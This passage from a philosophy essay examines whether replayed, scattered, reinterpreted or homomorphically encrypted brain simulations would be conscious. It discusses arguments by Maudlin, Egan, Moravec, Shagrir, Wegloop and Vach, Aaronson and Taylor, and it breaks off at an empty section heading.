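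Computational functionalists can also say that the experience ends with the first replay. The philosopher Arnold Zuboff described a similar scattered brain in 1981, and Maudlin replied that cutting the links between neurons destroys the program. Normally, neuron B wouldn't have fired if neuron A hadn't, but in the replay B fires whatever A does.

The same goes for a recorded computer simulation. Suppose a computer stores a simulated brain's state at each millisecond, and later copies one second of the recording, or 1,000 states, back into memory in order. Altering neuron 5's record at the tenth step of the original run would have changed the later states. If someone makes the same alteration during the replay, the eleventh stored state overwrites it.

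### Whether the replay could be conscious after all

The best reason to think the participant sees green is that the replay takes place in real neurons. Gidon and colleagues compare the brain to other organs. Replaying the muscle contractions and enzyme release in a stomach would digest food, and replaying the activity of heart cells would pump blood, even if the cells no longer affected one another. The storm objection doesn't apply, because nothing is simulated. But we know which activity matters in a stomach because we know what digestion is, whereas the dispute about the brain is over whether firing alone is the activity that matters.

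If the pattern of firing were enough to produce an experience, scientists wouldn't need a controller. About 8 billion people with 86 billion neurons each have about 7 × 10²⁰ neurons in total. If we divide a tenth of a second into milliseconds, a neuron can fire five times in about 75 million different patterns. So if firing times are fairly random, for almost any neuron in the recording, a great many neurons in other people's heads will happen to fire at the same moments. Strangers' neurons would then together produce an experience of green for a tenth of a second, again and again, even though they don't affect one another.

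Gidon and colleagues suggest that implants might provide evidence about whether neurons have to affect one another for an experience to occur. Electrodes in the visual cortex already let some blind people see spots of light and even colour. If neurons do have to affect one another, an implant that drove too large an area might reduce vision instead of improving it. But if the driven neurons sent the usual signals to the rest of the brain, the patient would report normal vision either way.

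### An amplifier that does nothing

Requiring neurons to affect one another excludes the forced replay, but the same team later described another replay that leaves those effects on one another intact. *Does neural computation feel like something?* (2025) reports a simulation of a brain with five neurons and two inputs. Green light switches on both inputs and makes all five neurons fire. Red or blue light switches on one input, and only one neuron fires.

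The team recorded the network's response to green light and attached a simulated voltage clamp to each neuron. The clamp is an amplifier that compares the neuron's voltage with the recording and injects current only if they differ. When the team showed the network red light, the clamps supplied the missing current and all five neurons fired. When the team showed it green light, the voltages already matched the recording, so the clamps injected no current and the neurons drove one another as usual.

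With the clamps on, all five neurons would have fired whatever colour the team had shown. The network can therefore no longer respond differently to other colours, although its response to green is unchanged. If experience depends on the computation, and the computation depends on those alternative responses, then switching on an amplifier that does nothing could end an experience. This case is harder for functionalists to answer than Olympia, because here an ordinary network produces all the activity.

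The paper notes that integrated information theory has the same consequence, because the clamps restrict what the neurons could do. It doesn't present this as a formal problem for the theory, which bases consciousness on what a system is rather than on what it is doing.

A functionalist who agrees with Klein can say that the clamps are like the foam around the glass. The clamps would interfere if the colour changed, but the neurons keep their own dispositions. *Does neural computation feel like something?* argues that the clamps belong to the computing system because they make some of its states unreachable. But the foam also prevents the glass from breaking, and it isn't part of the glass. The functionalist's reply requires a boundary between a system and its surroundings. Neurons have physical edges that could provide one, but it is harder to draw one around a simulated brain that shares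 its processor and memory with other programs.

Some philosophers define a cause by what would have happened without it. They might say the idle clamps remove the neurons' effects on one another, because with the clamps on, B would have fired even if A hadn't. But backups don't usually stop something from being a cause. If one child breaks a window with a stone while another stands ready to throw, the first child's throw still caused the break.

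The cases differ in two respects:

| Case | Do its present states affect its next ones in the right way? | Would it respond correctly to other data? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary brain simulation | Yes | Yes |
| Network with idle clamps | Yes | No |
| Olympia with chains, on the expected data | No | Yes |
| Olympia's arm alone | No | No |
| Forced replay | No | No |

The most plausible functionalist position is probably to require the right causal connections during the run, but not that the whole system, including anything attached to it, would have responded correctly to all other data. An unused chain or an idle clamp then makes no difference. This position is also compatible with Maudlin's principle, because in a forced replay a controller supplies the currents, so the physical activity is different.

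### Stored states and dust

Suppose the 1,000 recorded states stay on a disk and nobody ever loads them. If they came from a simulation, any experience presumably took place while that simulation was running. But the same bits could in principle have arisen by chance. It seems obvious that a disk filled by chance would feel nothing, yet some writers have argued that only the pattern of states matters.

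In the novel *Permutation City* (Greg Egan, 1994), Paul Durham makes a simulated copy of himself and runs it out of order, computing its state ten seconds ahead before computing the states in between. The copy ends up in the same state as it would have if run in order. According to the novel's "dust theory", experience depends on the pattern of states, however widely they are scattered in space and time. Random events across the universe would then contain any mind whose states one could pick out from them.

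Egan, in *The Dust Theory*, admits that Durham's experiment would almost certainly be impossible, because a computer would have to calculate thousands of intermediate states to reach a later one. He suggests the computer could calculate these states first in an unusual encoding and then in the ordinary one. He also says the experiment would prove nothing, since the copy's starting state determines its final state either way. Even the version that could work offers little support for the dust theory, because its states in the unusual encoding produce one another, while states in dust do not.

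The roboticist Moravec (1998), in *Simulation, Consciousness, Existence*, reaches a similar view by considering encodings. A simulation can store its numbers in binary or Roman numerals, as charges on a chip or marks on a tape, without making any difference to the simulated people. Moravec sees no limit to how indirect the encoding can be, so a clock could simulate a whole world if a book listed the world's state at each tick. Even the clock is unnecessary, because someone can read the book at any speed. He concludes that simulated worlds exist in the abstract, as Plato thought numbers did, and that a computer only gives us a view of them. He accepts that a simulated person's suffering would exist whether or not anyone ran the simulation.

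This argument goes wrong when it moves from changing the encoding to removing the computation. When programmers re-encode a running simulation, its states still produce one another. The ticks of the clock have no effect on the book's text, and the text on one page doesn't produce the text on the next. Moravec points out that a book can direct readers to different pages for different answers. Such a book could give the right responses, as a lookup table does, but if someone erased a line on one page, the later pages would stay the same.

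Requiring each state to help produce the next excludes the unread disk, the book and the dust, but allows pauses. A computer can save the five-hundredth state, stay off for a year, and then calculate the next state from the saved file. Maudlin likewise allows that a machine could complete one step every thousand years, and be disassembled most of the time, without changing its computational description.

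Egan answers this objection by saying that, according to the dust theory, causality is nothing more than correlation between states. But a correlation in a hand-picked sample means very little. Suppose someone tosses a coin a million times and keeps only the pairs of successive tosses that differ. In those pairs, heads always follows tails and tails always follows heads, but in the full record this happens only about half the time. Similarly, the states picked out of the dust follow the brain's rules because they were chosen to fit them, whereas a working processor follows its rules every time. A defender of the dust theory could define the states so artificially that the rules had no exceptions, as Putnam did with the rock, so the causal requirement still depends on limiting which states count.

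The web page *Dust* objects that finding the right states would take as much computation as the theory was meant to avoid. Aaronson makes a similar objection about the waterfall. A defender can reply that the scattered minds would exist even if nobody found those states.

Egan doesn't take the dust theory very seriously, because the world is too orderly. If every possible observer existed in the dust, he argues, those in chaotic surroundings would outnumber those in orderly ones by billions to one. For example, if an orderly environment required 30 more random bits to come out right, only about one observer in a billion would live in an orderly environment. This is good evidence against the full theory if we should expect to be typical observers, but it doesn't show that one particular disk has no experience.

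Moravec (1999), in *Existence as Ascription*, imagines a conscious AI system living in a virtual world inside a computer. The experimenter dies, and an accident destroys the only device that can translate the system's states. The computer keeps running. Later, someone rebuilds the device, and the system describes its life since the accident. Moravec infers that it was interpreting itself all along, and that we should therefore accept every interpretation that contains a self-aware observer. But the system can describe that time only because its earlier states left memories in its later ones, and data on a disk that nobody had run would have gained no new memories.

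## One computation that can be read as two simulations

Moravec would accept every interpretation under which a machine contains a self-aware observer. Most of these interpretations fail if each state has to help produce the next. But some machines meet even Chalmers's strict conditions under two interpretations at once. Both interpretations would still be correct if the data were different, unlike Putnam's interpretation of a rock, which he fitted to a single run. This makes such machines a better test of whether a computer's physical state determines what it experiences.

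### Changing the labels

If we swap the meanings of the two voltages throughout a circuit, every AND gate becomes an OR gate and every OR gate becomes an AND gate. NOT gates stay the same, because they reverse their input whichever voltage means true. The relabelled circuit usually computes a different function, but it computes that function correctly for every input.

Bytes allow less freedom. One adding circuit serves both unsigned numbers and two's complement, but other operations treat them differently. Suppose a program halves a particle's distance from the origin by shifting its byte one place to the right. This leaves the leading place empty, and the processor can fill it either with 0 or with a copy of the old leading bit. If the byte is 11000000, which is 192 or −64, the results are:

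| Leading place | New byte | Unsigned | Two's complement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filled with 0 | 01100000 | 192 becomes 96 | −64 becomes 96 |
| Filled with a copy | 11100000 | 192 becomes 224 | −64 becomes −32 |

A right shift halves an unsigned number if it fills the leading bit with 0, and a two's complement number if it copies the leading bit, so processors have separate instructions for the two. Shifts therefore narrow down the possible readings of a program, as comparisons do. Other readings remain possible, such as measuring every position in the opposite direction.

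In *On Two Different Kinds of Computational Indeterminacy*, Papayannopoulos, Fresco and Shagrir point out that an adder can also serve as a multiplier. Suppose it takes 2 and 3 and gives 5. If each number x stands for 2ˣ, the same adder takes 4 and 8 and gives 32, which is their product. Similarly, the user of a slide rule adds two lengths, but the marks are spaced so that the total length shows the product of two numbers.

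### Gates with three levels

When we turn AND into OR, we divide the voltages at the same point as before and only exchange the names of the two ranges. Shagrir describes gates whose voltages we can divide at either of two points. Call a voltage low if it is below 2.5 V, middle if it is between 2.5 V and 5 V, and high if it is above 5 V. Two of his gates, P and S, work as follows:

| Inputs | Output of P | Output of S |
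|---|---|---|
| High, high | High | High |
| High, middle | Middle | Middle |
| Middle, middle | Middle | Middle |
| High, low | Middle | Low |
| Middle, low | Middle | Low |
| Low, low | Low | Low |

If 1 means high and 0 means anything lower, both gates compute AND. If 1 means middle or high and 0 means low, S still computes AND, but P computes OR, because its output is low only when both inputs are low.

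An engineer can connect these gates in the order S, P, S, P. The series is AND, AND, AND, AND with the dividing line at 5 V, and AND, OR, AND, OR with the line at 2.5 V. S gates can also run the same computation on two different sets of data. If both inputs to an S gate are 3 V, the gate computes 0 AND 0 = 0 with the line at 5 V, and 1 AND 1 = 1 with the line at 2.5 V.

Both readings meet Chalmers's conditions, since each wire is a separate region and each gate gives the right output for every combination of inputs. The readings also don't conflict, because a wire at 3 V is above 2.5 V and below 5 V, and both are physical facts about it.

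Papayannopoulos and colleagues call this functional indeterminacy, because the two readings give the system different structures. They call it interpretative indeterminacy when two readings share a structure and differ only in what the system's states stand for. Their examples of functional indeterminacy include a three-level gate that computes exclusive OR under one division of its voltages and OR under another. Swapping true and false can't turn one function into the other.

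Shagrir suggests that engineers could use gates like these to build a system that runs the automaton for a mind and, at the same time, another automaton of equal complexity. Three levels are too few to do this for every pair of automata. For example, a NOT gate can't work under both readings when its input is a middle voltage. That input is 0 with the line at 5 V and 1 with the line at 2.5 V, so the output would have to be above 5 V to be 1 on the first reading and below 2.5 V to be 0 on the second. Two independent bits have four combinations, so a wire needs at least four levels to carry them. Shagrir allows for gates with more levels, which could avoid this problem.

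### Attempts to pick one computation

Copeland and Shagrir (2026), in *The Indeterminacy of Computation*, call a system computationally indeterminate when it could be computing any of several functions and there is no fact about which one it computes. Such indeterminacy might be useful to a brain. Fresco, Copeland and Wolf think it gives some support to the idea that one structure of neurons can perform several cognitive functions, each with its own computation.

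This indeterminacy also needn't stop scientists from settling on one description. Papayannopoulos, Fresco and Shagrir argue in *Computational indeterminacy and explanations in cognitive science* that the methods scientists use to confirm physical hypotheses can also give them good reason to choose one computational description. But a computational functionalist who claims that a machine has a single experience needs more than a good reason to prefer one description, because some fact about the machine has to make one of the computations the source of that experience.

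The machine's connections to the world might provide this fact. If any output above 2.5 V moves a robot's arm, it seems natural to say that gate P computes OR. Shagrir replies that we can also divide the arm's movements in two ways. If a middle output moves the arm a little and a high output moves it a lot, "moving" can mean any movement or only a large one.

The computation may instead depend on what the system's states are about. Shagrir argues in *On Egan's Conception of Computation* that this content determines which mathematical function a system computes. Egan regards content as a gloss, and notes in *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir* that if Shagrir is right, describing a system as computing something is partly a gloss too. *From computational indeterminacy to the causal relevance of mental content* (2026) uses indeterminacy to argue that content can be causally relevant even if computation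 is insensitive to it. None of this helps someone who thinks the computation alone fixes the experience, because something else would have to supply the content that selects the computation.

According to Papayannopoulos and colleagues, Coelho Mollo and Dewhurst identify a system's computation with its most basic structure. Gate P would then compute a function with three values, rather than AND or OR. Shagrir thinks applying such a rule to minds would be ad hoc, because it would imply that a person has no mind if some of her neurons turned out to have three stable states instead of two.

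### Two bits in one number

In *Ambiguous encryption implies that consciousness cannot be simulated*, Wegloop and Vach describe a machine whose two readings are fully independent. They simplify a scheme for homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate on scrambled data without unscrambling it. Their version may not be secure, but its arithmetic is easy to follow.

The key is a prime number p. To encrypt a bit x, we add a multiple of the key, which gives

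c = x + pq

where q is any whole number except zero. To decrypt c, we divide it by p and keep the remainder. The number 10 is 1 + 3 × 3, so it stands for 1 under key 3. It is also 0 + 5 × 2, so it stands for 0 under key 5. Four numbers cover every combination:

| Number | Under key 3 | Under key 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 1 |
| 16 | 1 | 1 |

The computer replaces each logic gate with arithmetic:

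AND(x, y) = xy

OR(x, y) = 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y)

NOT(x) = 1 − x

These formulas give the usual answers for ordinary bits. They also work for encrypted bits, because the extra multiples of the key only ever produce more multiples of the key, which disappear when we take the remainder. The computer doesn't use the key, so one calculation serves both readings:

| Calculation | Result | Under key 3 | Under key 5 |
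|---|---|---|---|
| AND(10, 16) = 10 × 16 | 160 | 1 AND 1 = 1 | 0 AND 1 = 0 |
| OR(15, 6) = 1 − (−14) × (−5) | −69 | 0 OR 0 = 0 | 0 OR 1 = 1 |
| NOT(10) = 1 − 10 | −9 | NOT 1 = 0 | NOT 0 = 1 |

We find the remainder of a negative number by adding the key repeatedly until the result is no longer negative. For example, −69 + 70 = 1, so −69 stands for 1 under key 5.

Wegloop and Vach also work through a circuit with ten gates and nine inputs. The inputs are 15, 6, 10, 16, 16, 15, 10, 6 and 10, which stand for 001110101 under key 3 and 010110010 under key 5. The output is −1,223,600,000, which stands for 1 under key 3 and 0 under key 5. The circuit gives the same two answers when it runs on each set of ordinary bits separately. Wegloop and Vach prove that suitable numbers exist for any two different primes, so a single list of numbers can encrypt any two files of the same length.

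### The contradiction

Wegloop and Vach imagine someone sitting in a room and watching a screen while a camera and microphone record what the person does. A program takes the same video as input and produces the same recording as output. In one video someone asks "What is your name?", and in another a cat plays with yarn. One list of numbers encrypts the question video under key 3 and the cat video under key 5, and the computer runs the encrypted version of the program on this list. The argument can be set out as follows:

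1. If a program behaves exactly as a person would, running it produces the experience that the person would have.
2. The experience that a run produces depends only on the algorithm and its input, not on where the input came from.
3. If we encrypt the question video with key 3, run the program, and decrypt the output with key 3, we get the behaviour of someone who hears the question. So the run produces the experience of hearing the question.
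4. If we do the same with the cat video and key 5, we get the behaviour of someone watching the cat. So the run produces the experience of watching the cat.
5. The same algorithm runs on the same list of numbers both times, so the experience must be the same.
6. Hearing the question and watching the cat are different experiences.

Wegloop and Vach conclude that if the second premise is true, the first is false. If the second is false, the experience depends on how someone produced the list. But a random number generator could have produced the same list, so nobody would know which history gives the intended experience. Either way, they say, a computer can't simulate consciousness, by which they mean that it can't reliably produce the experience a particular person would have. They allow that the machine may have some other experience.

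Many functionalists would reject the first premise, because it implies that a lookup table with the right outputs has a person's experiences. The problem remains without that premise, because the encrypted program carries out every gate of the original program under both keys and so has the internal structure that a lookup table lacks. Someone who thinks running the right computation is enough for an experience still seems committed to both experiences.

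That is a contradiction only if the run can't produce both experiences. The first premise rules out producing both, because Wegloop and Vach take it to mean that the program's experience is indistinguishable from the person's, with nothing added. A functionalist can make the weaker claim that running the computation produces at least the person's experience. The run may then produce two separate experiences, one of hearing the question and one of watching the cat.

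### What each register holds

Wegloop and Vach don't take the next step, but their arithmetic supports this answer. Adding or subtracting 15 never changes a number's remainder under key 3 or key 5, because 15 is a multiple of both. So we can replace every number in the machine with its remainder after division by 15. 15 becomes 0 and 16 becomes 1, while 10 and 6 stay the same. The gates' results also reduce to these four numbers. For example, 160 becomes 10, and both −69 and −9 become 6.

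Each register, which stores one of these numbers, now holds a pair of bits. The number 0 is the pair (0, 0), 10 is (1, 0), 6 is (0, 1) and 1 is (1, 1). Every gate acts on the two bits separately. If an engineer stored them in separate memory cells, the results would be the same, and it would be obvious that the computer was running two simulations side by side.

Programmers already do something similar when they use a 64-bit processor to run 64 copies of a circuit at once. Applying AND to two 64-bit words performs 64 separate AND operations, one for each copy. Programmers don't see any ambiguity about which copy is really running, because all 64 are.

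Interfering with the machine also shows that the two simulations are separate. Suppose a technician changes one register from 0 to 10 during the run. Its bit under key 3 changes from 0 to 1, while its bit under key 5 stays at 0. The key 3 simulation may then change course, but the key 5 simulation continues as it would have without the interference. Each simulation taken alone also meets Chalmers's conditions, because each of its bits has its own register and the rules hold for every combination.

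Wegloop and Vach point out that their machine could hold two video calls at once with as many runs of the program as one call normally needs. Each register has to distinguish four values instead of two, so the machine has about twice the memory of an ordinary simulation as well as twice the output.

Without the reduction to 15, the machine can contain a third simulation. Every whole number leaves a remainder of 0 or 1 after division by 2, so 2 also works as a key. Under key 2, 15 stands for 1, while 10, 6 and 16 stand for 0. The gates still work. For instance, OR(15, 6) gives −69, which is odd and so stands for 1, the correct result for 1 OR 0. Nobody chose the video that this key reveals, and it would probably look like static. If the brain's starting state is built into the program rather than included in the encrypted list, the simulated person would react to the static. Reducing the numbers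 removes this simulation, because subtracting 15 turns odd numbers into even ones. The number of simulations can therefore depend on details that the designers never considered, but it is still a fact about how the machine works.

Wegloop and Vach consider the possibility that a computation creates every experience it can be interpreted as simulating. They object that ordinary physical processes, such as the shaking of a box of sand, would then create a huge number of experiences. Suppose a simulation has an input and an output of 100 bits each, and we look for them in 200 yes-or-no facts about the positions of the grains. There are about 9 × 10⁵⁸ ways to choose 100 of these facts, but only about 10³⁰ possible outputs. They estimate that some choice that matches the input will therefore match the output almost at once.

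This objection works only if matching a single input to a single output is enough. With a different input, the chosen grains would almost certainly give the wrong output, whereas the encrypted machine gives the right output for any input under both keys. A functionalist can therefore accept that the machine has two experiences without accepting that the sand has any.

The machine is also a special case. A register that can hold only 0 or 1 can't store two independent bits, so the construction doesn't show that every brain simulation contains another one. It refutes the claim that every program that behaves like a person has that person's experience and no other, but it gives little reason to think that an ordinary simulation of someone drinking coffee wouldn't taste coffee.

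### Two minds in one machine

The encrypted machine fits Chalmers's view that one computer can have two minds, although its two simulations share every register.

Shagrir considers a machine that runs the same mind twice with different data, so that one mind sees a ball as wholly red and the other sees it as wholly blue. He accepts that neither mind has to know about the other, so nobody has a contradictory experience. But in *Can a brain possess two minds* (2012), he argues that such cases count against the view that the right computation is enough for a mind, partly because they undermine the assumption that the mental supervenes on the physical.

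This objection is convincing only if each physical state has to fix a single experience rather than several. In a machine built from multi-level gates, one mind could depend on which wires are above 5 V and the other on which are above 2.5 V. Neither mind could then change without a change in the voltages, as supervenience requires.

Shagrir also thinks the extra minds would be deluded and would have no effect on behaviour. If a robot's arm responds only to the key 3 simulation, the simulated person under key 5 may believe that she is moving an arm when she isn't. This is disturbing, but a brain in a vat fed false signals would be equally deceived, and few people would conclude that it had no experience.

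The possibility of two minds also matters morally. Wegloop and Vach suggest that simulating a suffering person and simulating a happy one might be ethically equivalent, because neither simulation would generally have the experience it appears to have. But if both simulations are running and each has the experience it appears to have, they aren't equivalent. Someone with only key 3 could watch a contented person without learning that the same registers also held a person in pain.

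It is harder to say how many minds there are when both simulations are the same. Suppose the list encrypts the cat video under both keys. After the reduction to 15, every register holds only 0 or 1, and the machine does what it would do for one ordinary simulation. The gates would also handle 10 and 6 correctly, but those values never occur. If this unused capacity counts, two people are watching the cat, but there may be just one if only the actual activity counts. This is a version of Maudlin's question about parts that never move. The number of experiences is in doubt, but either way they are all of watching a cat.

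### Readings that keep the same structure

Two minds can't explain away a mere change of labels, because both readings then depend on the same physical facts. Suppose a program stores each simulated particle's position as three numbers, and we read every number with the opposite sign. Every particle is now on the other side of the origin, and the simulated person's heart is on her right. The particles still obey the same laws. For two charged particles, the law is

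ma₁ = kQ₁Q₂(r₁ − r₂) / |r₁ − r₂|³

where r₁ and r₂ are the particles' positions, Q₁ and Q₂ are their charges, k is a constant, m is the mass of the particle at r₁, and a₁ is its acceleration. Reversing every position also reverses the acceleration, so both sides of the equation change sign and it remains true. The weak nuclear force does distinguish left from right, but it has no significant role in brain chemistry.

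So the causal pattern in the hardware doesn't settle whether the simulated person is lifting her left hand or her right. This is a problem for anyone who thinks her experience depends on what the stored numbers represent. But someone who thinks only the pattern of causes matters can say both readings describe the same experience. All the relations inside the simulation are the same under both readings, so if she lifts the hand farther from her heart under one, she does so under the other. A mirror-image person in mirror-image surroundings might not feel anything different.

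Reading the program's numbers as logarithms, as on a slide rule, produces a stranger world. Under the ordinary reading, a particle might move steadily from 1 to 2 to 3. If x stands for 2ˣ, the same particle moves from 2 to 4 to 8, doubling its distance from the origin at every step. If we reinterpret the program's other operations to match, both readings have the same pattern of causes but describe very different motions. A theory based on representation has to explain why the simulated person lives in one of these worlds and not the other, but a theory based on structure doesn't, because both readings share the same structure.

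A theory based on structure fails to fix a definite experience only if a relabelling swaps two of the machine's own states and leaves the whole pattern unchanged. An automaton that alternates between A and B has this symmetry, since each state leads to the other and nothing in the pattern distinguishes them. If one state were supposed to be the taste of coffee and the other a toothache, the pattern wouldn't determine which experience the machine was having now.

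A brain probably has no symmetry that swaps the taste of coffee with a toothache. The taste of coffee tends to lead to another sip, while a toothache leads to a hand on the jaw, and a swap would have to match every such effect and every connection between the neurons involved. Nobody can check this yet, because no one has a complete map of a human brain's connections. The closest thing to such a symmetry may be the rough likeness between the brain's left and right halves. Even if the halves matched exactly, that would only leave open whether the toothache was on the left or the right.

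## Encrypted simulations whose key is lost

Wegloop and Vach simplified homomorphic encryption so much that their version is easy to break. A secure version raises a different problem for anyone who thinks a simulated brain could be conscious. A computer could run the simulation correctly, but even someone who knew its hardware perfectly would have no practical way to find out what the simulated person was experiencing.

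### What the encryption guarantees

In Wegloop and Vach's scheme, 15 and 6 both stand for 0 under key 3. Anyone who knows this can find the key, because it must divide both numbers. Secure schemes prevent this by adding noise. In one of the simplest, we encrypt a bit by choosing a small number, even for 0 and odd for 1, and adding a large multiple of the key. If the key is 1,001, the arithmetic might go as follows:

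| | Number | Remainder after division by 1,001 | Bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| An encryption of 1 | 37,042 | 5 | 1 |
| An encryption of 0 | 52,058 | 6 | 0 |
| Their sum | 89,100 | 11 | 1 |
| Their product | 1,928,332,436 | 30 | 0 |

Adding the numbers performs exclusive OR on the bits, and multiplying them performs AND. With a constant 1, these two operations are enough to build any logic circuit. But the noise grows, and can make decryption give the wrong bit. For example, multiplying numbers with remainders of 30 and 40 gives noise of 1,200, which leaves 199 after division by the key. Because 199 is odd, the result decrypts as 1 instead of 0. In 2009 the cryptographer Craig Gentry showed that the computer can get a fresh encryption of the same bit, with less noise, by running the decryption procedure in encrypted form on an encrypted copy of the key.

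As Gentry explains in *Computing on the edge of chaos* (2014), it then makes no difference whether we decrypt the data before or after the calculation:

D(V(F, c)) = F(D(c))

Here c is the encrypted data, D is decryption, F is a program, and V(F, c) is the result of running F in encrypted form. If F is one step of a brain simulation, running a thousand encrypted steps and then decrypting gives the same brain state as running a thousand ordinary steps. Decryption requires the secret key, but encrypting the data and running the program in encrypted form require only a public key, which anyone may have.

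Cryptographers define security with a game. An attacker picks two messages of the same length, receives an encryption of one, and has to guess which it is. The scheme is secure if no feasible procedure guesses right noticeably more than half the time. "Feasible" means that the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the key's length, which rules out an attacker with unlimited time, who could try every key. If the messages were two brain states, one of someone tasting coffee and one of someone with a toothache, an attacker limited to feasible procedures could measure every voltage in the machine and still not guess noticeably better than chance.

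The machine does reveal a few things, such as the length of the data, which sets an upper limit on the size of the message. The number of steps can't depend on the encrypted data, because a run that finished early would reveal something about it. An ordinary program might save time by skipping silent neurons, but an encrypted one has to update them all, so an hour of deep sleep takes as long to simulate as an hour of basketball. The output is also encrypted, so a visitor with the public key could encrypt a greeting and feed it to the simulated person's ears but couldn't understand the reply.

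Nobody has proved that any such scheme is secure. Gentry points out that we don't know whether strong cryptography is possible, partly because mathematicians haven't settled whether P = NP, that is, whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. If so, attackers could find secret keys quickly. Even a proof that P and NP differ might not show that the schemes are secure, because they depend on more specific problems being hard. In *Fully Homomorphic Encryption without Bootstrapping*, Brakerski, Gentry and Vaikuntanathan claim security only "against known attacks". They rely on "learning with errors", the problem of finding hidden numbers from many sums that are each slightly wrong. If the sums were exact, school algebra would find the numbers. With small errors and hundreds of unknowns, nobody knows a quick method, even for a quantum computer.

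### Drucker's encrypted brain

Andy Drucker, then a student of Aaronson's, proposed a thought experiment that Aaronson published in *Could a Quantum Computer Have Subjective Experience?* (2014). A computer runs a homomorphically encrypted simulation of someone's brain, and the only copy of the secret key is hidden in another galaxy. To everyone in our galaxy, the machine seems to be turning random strings into other random strings. Drucker asked whether it would still be producing that person's consciousness.

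The machine seems to meet Chalmers's conditions for running a program. Each bit of the simulated brain can have its own stretch of memory, and the rules hold even for combinations of states that never occur. A technician without the secret key could even stimulate neuron 5 by encrypting the value for "firing" with the public key and writing the result over the neuron's record. The simulation would then continue as the brain would have if neuron 5 had fired, although she couldn't see the effect.

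The decoding also performs very little of the computation. In a fully homomorphic scheme, decrypting a result takes the same effort however long the calculation was, whereas anyone reading a brain state off Putnam's rock has to calculate that state first.

Whether the bits are real states of the machine is more doubtful. In an ordinary chip, a 1 is a voltage above some threshold, and the next gate responds to it. In the encrypted machine, a vast range of numbers stand for 1, and no circuit can respond noticeably to the difference between a 1 and a 0. If one did, an attacker could copy it and break the encryption. Still, every encryption of 1 has an odd remainder, and the machine's arithmetic treats the remainders correctly at every step. This may not satisfy someone who thinks a computational state must be a physically natural grouping, but Chalmers doesn't require that.

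### Aaronson's suggestion about the arrow of time

Aaronson tentatively suggests that computation isn't enough, and that a conscious system must also "participate fully in the Arrow of Time", meaning that it must keep amplifying microscopic fluctuations into large-scale records that nothing can undo. This involves irreversible decoherence, in which a system becomes so entangled with its surroundings that its possible quantum states no longer interfere with one another.

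An ordinary computer has what Aaronson calls a clean digital abstraction layer. We can copy its bits and use the copy to predict what the machine will do, apart from random noise with known statistics. He considers it an open question whether brains have such a layer. If they don't, it may be physically impossible to copy someone's mind.

He thinks the encrypted brain might not be conscious on this view, because the fluctuations it amplified would be "in the clear", or unencrypted, and would leak information. But randomness alone needn't leak anything important. If a visible coin toss determines whether a simulated synapse releases its transmitter, the synapse's own state can stay encrypted. The leak matters only if the fluctuations are part of the mind rather than an input to it. In that case, because the bits of an ordinary digital simulation don't include the fluctuations, it wouldn't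 be conscious either, and encryption makes little difference.

Aaronson admits that he has no convincing independent argument for this condition. He recommends considering it because it would resolve several puzzles at once, including those about lookup tables and simulations run backwards. Whether a record is permanent may depend on what happens billions of years later, so whether a system meets the condition for consciousness now may depend on that too. Aaronson accepts this strange consequence.

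### Alice's emails and the black hole

Aaronson returned to encrypted brains in 2022, in *On black holes, holography, the Quantum Extended Church-Turing Thesis, fully homomorphic encryption*, which describes an example by the physicist Daniel Gottesman. Alice has some encrypted emails and the public key, but not the secret key. Decrypting the emails would take her time that grows exponentially with the key's length. So she uploads her brain to a computer, encrypts the simulation with the public key, and runs it on the emails. Inside the encryption, the simulated Alice presumably reads them as plain text. She can't tell anyone outside what they say without breaking the encryption. Running the computation backwards would get her out, but she would forget what she had read.

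Gottesman was commenting on a proposal by the physicist Leonard Susskind. In some theories, a universe with gravity has an exact counterpart without gravity on its boundary, so every fact about one corresponds to a fact about the other. Translating between them seems quick for most things but seems to take exponential time for the inside of a black hole. Aaronson suggests treating this translation as a kind of homomorphic encryption. If a quantum computer simulated the boundary, a simulated Alice could jump into the black hole and see what was inside without doing the slow calculation.

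From the outside, this does not refute the thesis that a quantum computer can efficiently simulate everything in nature, because the computer performs only an ordinary quantum calculation. Any challenge to the thesis depends on taking the simulated Alice's point of view, and Aaronson says that this moves the question out of physics and into philosophy of mind.

Nobody designed the scrambling in these theories. If such a universe contained real people, it would be odd for an astronaut to lose consciousness on entering a black hole just because her state had become hard to read from the boundary. This is only an analogy, because unlike our universe, the ones these theories describe have a negative cosmological constant, and nobody has proved that the translation is hard.

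### Taylor's argument

Jessica Taylor, writing as jessicata (2025), in *Homomorphically encrypted consciousness and its implications*, develops Drucker's case into a longer argument. She is mainly concerned with what the simulated person believes, and sets aside questions about the felt quality of colours. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The physical state of the universe fixes every mental state in it.
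2. A digital computer could be conscious, for instance by running a brain simulation.
3. If so, an encrypted version with the key nearby would be conscious too.
4. Moving the key farther away makes no difference.
5. Destroying the distant key makes no difference either.
6. Without the key, no efficient calculation leads from the physical state to the simulated person's beliefs.
7. So physics fixes what this person believes, but nobody could efficiently work it out from physics.

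Taylor calls the first premise natural supervenience. It implies that some function f maps physical states to mental states, but not that f is easy to compute.

For the third premise, Taylor imagines a company that employs simulated people and encrypts them so that they can work without experiencing the work. When the company decrypts the results, it finds everything they would normally have produced, perhaps including papers about consciousness. She doubts that encryption could have removed the experience, since it only adds a layer between the program and the hardware, as running one computer inside another does.

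If the key's distance from the computer mattered, moving the key one centimetre might end the experience, and moving it back might restore it. Taylor also imagines running the whole simulation while the key is a light year away, then fetching the key and decrypting the results. It would be strange if an unconscious process produced these results when a conscious one would have produced the same results with the key nearby. She doesn't think someone's experience could depend on whether the key is destroyed a light year away, since that event has no effect on them. It would also be odd if the experience returned at the moment someone later guessed the key.

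The second premise is the most widely disputed. Biological theorists reject it for brain simulations, and integrated information theorists deny that an ordinary computer would have the simulated person's experience, whether or not the simulation is encrypted. For people who accept the second premise, the third is the most doubtful. A machine that produces a conscious person's words isn't necessarily conscious, because a lookup table could produce them too. A better reason to think the encrypted machine is conscious is that it preserves the brain's pattern of causes, but it does so only if odd and even remainders are real enough states to form such a pattern.

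The fifth premise can also be disputed. Someone chose the key in the past, so a complete history of the universe might still reveal it. Taylor replies that a person's present experience shouldn't depend directly on the distant past. She adds that the machine's starting state could in principle have arisen at random, without anyone choosing a key. Someone who thinks a machine's history helps determine what its states mean can reject this reply, but must then accept that two physically identical machines could differ in experience.

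### Whether the mind exceeds physics

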